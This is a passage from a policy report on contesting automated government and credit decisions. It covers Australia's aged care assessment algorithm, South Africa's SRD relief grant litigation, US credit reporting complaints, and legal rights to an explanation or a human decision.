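In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked in parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care". Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, defended the government's reforms by saying that the algorithm relies on assessors' input rather than replacing it, and that the tool makes decisions accurate and consistent (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

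Officials told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20% to 25% of packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Recipients had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which officials took as a sign that some had been given more than they needed.

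This is a serious argument, because human discretion produces errors that almost never show up in appeal figures. Someone who gets too much help has no reason to ask for a review. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also not spend a budget because they cannot find a care worker. Consistency is useful only if the formula is right. A rule that always underestimates the needs of people with a particular illness is consistent, but it gives all of them too little help.

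#### Reading the review figures

People can ask the department to review a decision. It received 989 requests in little more than half a year after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25.

Even so, requests are rare. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they have continued at that pace, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request.

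The increase may be due to more errors. Publicity may also have contributed, since politicians and journalists were telling people that the tool made mistakes. The loss of the override may matter most. Previously, an assessor who thought the result was wrong could correct it during the home visit, so the error did not appear in the figures. Now the same error can be corrected only if a frail person, or someone acting for them, asks for a review.

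By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests:

- It changed or set aside 132 decisions.
- It upheld 92.
- It recorded 215 requests as withdrawn.
- It found that 102 had no legal standing.

These add up to 541, which leaves 65 of the 606 unexplained. The success rate is 22% across all 606, but 59% across the 224 decisions that the department either upheld or changed. An earlier count, given to the Senate, was 24 changed decisions out of 181, or 13%.

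The 215 withdrawals matter more than either rate. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment gave them what they needed, while others may have gone into hospital or given up. Unless the department records the reasons, nobody can tell how many of these people had their problem solved.

Adrian Morgan, who manages a home care company in Queensland, said assessors had rejected 37% of its requests to raise a client's funding level, compared with almost none before November 2025. The company has an interest in the outcome because it earns more from clients with higher funding, but a sudden change in its clients is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

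#### What the government changed, and what the Ombudsman found

On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly failed to detect how fast they were deteriorating. Delay can make even a correct decision wrong for these patients, because their needs may have changed again by the time it arrives.

The government then added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding does not seem to match a person's needs. Assessors can change what goes into the tool, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The pathway can therefore correct a wrong or missing answer, but it cannot help someone whose answers are all correct and whose illness the formula handles badly. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the change as sensible but asked for clearer ways to appeal, while HelloCare saw it as a modest administrative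 fix.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose predecessor had wrongly accepted Robodebt as lawful in 2017, published the results of a formal investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the tool a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, one to make automated decisions open to review and the other to have a body audit them.

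The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. It had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the report, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether independent experts could use it to reproduce a result.

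The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, and the error rate is still unknown after a year of use and 989 requests for review. The government expects a new review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority formulas, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

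A parliamentary committee went further in late November. It recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee's interim report linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care.

A bill from opposition senator Anne Ruston would restore the override, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment. The petition's organiser writes that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

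The tool clearly meets two parts of the claim because it is highly autonomous and hard to contest. Its data are thin for people whose condition the fixed questions describe poorly. But there is little sign that it was deployed early among the poor, because the scheme covers older Australians generally, including those who can afford to top up their care.

### South Africa's relief grant

Appeals are of little use if the reviewer relies on the same records as the original decision. That is the complaint about appeals for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020 for people with almost no income. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month, roughly half of what the country's statisticians say a person needs for food alone.

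Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes a system in which people apply online and the social security agency automatically checks their bank accounts and government databases. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated verdict as final. Appeals were also online.

The bank check could treat any deposit as income. Suppose a woman's neighbour has no bank account and asks a relative to send money through the woman's account. The bank's record of the deposit would be accurate, but it would not show whose money it was. A temporary loan could be mistaken for income in the same way. As with HMRC's travel data, the applicant could supply the missing fact in a sentence.

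In 2022 there were 5.6 million recipients, down from 16 million at the start. The government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million. The difference does not measure mistakes, because income rules also excluded people and others never managed to apply. People who could not get online do not appear in the figures for refusals or appeals.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. Their case centres on two figures, which Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*: the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time, and 99% of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but if both are roughly right, the appeal system was not working. Even if people appealed at random, careful reviewers would overturn about a third of the refusals, and more if people with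 good grounds are likelier to appeal. Without the 33% figure, the 99% rejection rate might have been mistaken for evidence that the checks were accurate.

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. He found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and to social security. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that he also ordered the government to accept applications in person, to increase the grant progressively and to raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living.

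Twala held that the SRD grant system was designed with an ulterior purpose of excluding people, according to *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026). If the finding stands, it will be some of the strongest evidence that an organisation gained from obstacles to contesting its decisions, as in the cost-of-error model described earlier. Cigna, by contrast, had only estimated how many patients would appeal.

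The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. The National Treasury warned that complying with the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. Accurate vetting alone would cost less, since paying the current R370 a month to all 18.3 million people in the original target group would cost about R81 billion a year. The Treasury's figure must also include larger payments, more people or both.

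The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. About eight million people now receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The government's plan for a permanent income support policy is on hold until the court rules.

This case comes close to meeting all four parts of the claim. The records don't contain the deciding fact, the automated decision was often final, and appeals hardly ever succeeded. The scheme was also the country's first large, fully digital social grant, and it served people with almost nothing. The case lacks a comparison with better-off South Africans, such as how the tax authority treats someone whose bank deposits look like undeclared income.

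### Credit complaints in the United States

According to PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, and about 5.8 million of them (88%) concerned credit or consumer reporting. That volume is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot contest automated decisions.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

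These duties work best for someone whose record contains a false entry. A person refused because of "too few accounts" has been given an accurate reason, so there is nothing to dispute. The seven million adults without any credit record have no entry to correct. Others never apply. PYMNTS reports that 42% of consumers expect a lender to turn them down for a new credit card, nearly three times the actual refusal rate among people without cards. The complaint figures therefore reflect people with files and show little about the people on whom lenders have the least data.

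Complaint counts also do not show how many errors occur. According to the American law firm Goodwin, credit reporting complaints rose from about 70,000 a month in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025. Errors in credit reports are unlikely to have increased that much in under three years. The bureau has pointed to other causes, including third parties who file on consumers' behalf, wider awareness of the complaints system and people following up on unresolved cases.

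Software has also made complaining easier, which can reduce the weight each complaint gets. The regulator acknowledged that consumers use tools such as ChatGPT to draft complaints, and that credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases. A valid complaint may therefore be rejected because it contains a sentence copied from a template.

Complaining does not ensure a correction either. In 2025 companies closed about 540,800 complaints with an administrative response, which they use when they cannot confirm that the person is a customer because of fraud, scams or identity theft. A victim of identity theft may therefore struggle to prove who they are to the company that holds the false record.

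Regulators have found the same weakness in ordinary disputes. In January 2025 Equifax, one of the three main credit bureaus, agreed to pay a $15 million penalty after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that it had not properly investigated disputes and had deferred too much to the companies that supplied the disputed data. In a continuing case, the regulator alleges that Experian, another of the three, failed more than two million times to tell data suppliers about disputes.

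People cannot always detect the errors that affect them. In early 2022 a coding change at Equifax lowered the credit scores of more than 75,000 New Yorkers. Borrowers could see a lower score but could not tell that software had caused it, and every entry in their credit files might have been correct. New York's attorney general settled the case for $725,000, including penalties, or less than $10 per person affected.

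Federal enforcement shrank as complaints rose. Within five months of the change of administration in January 2025, the regulator dropped six cases involving credit reporting law. It also largely suspended new rules and enforcement in this field, though it continued the Experian case. It proposed to supervise only credit reporting companies with annual receipts above $41 million, up from $7 million, and estimated that at least six would remain under supervision. It argued that inspecting small firms diverts limited resources from the large ones, which hold most consumers' records.

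Credit therefore only partly fits the fourth part of the claim. Borrowers with credit files can learn the reason for a refusal and dispute it far more easily than a grant applicant in South Africa can. But getting a result is much harder for them than filing a dispute, and it depends partly on whether a regulator acts on the complaints it collects.

### Legal rights to an explanation or a human decision

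The most general right, in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. This works as a ban in principle, so nobody has to invoke it. There are exceptions, such as when a national law authorises the decision, but the organisation must still protect the person's interests. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

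Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made this right more useful. In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau Schufa, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. By the logic of the Schufa ruling, Australia's home care assessments would probably count as automated, even though an assessor formally makes each decision.

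The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. This right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems by up to 16 months. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European equivalent of Robodebt or of HMRC's travel checks could fall outside it while remaining subject to the GDPR.

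Britain has loosened its version of the European rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, lets organisations make such decisions on wider grounds than before, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards described earlier apply only where no human was meaningfully involved. HMRC says its staff decided every suspension of child benefit, so by its account these safeguards would not have covered the families it wrongly flagged.

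The United States has no general federal right to a human decision or an explanation, though credit applicants have the rights described above. The Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the Constitution requires a state to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. A similar rule in Britain would have spared eligible families weeks without child benefit.

California has gone further than federal law. Under regulations that took effect in January 2026, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about loans, housing or jobs, for example, must tell people in advance, explain the result on request and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover private companies, so they give benefit claimants no new rights against the state.
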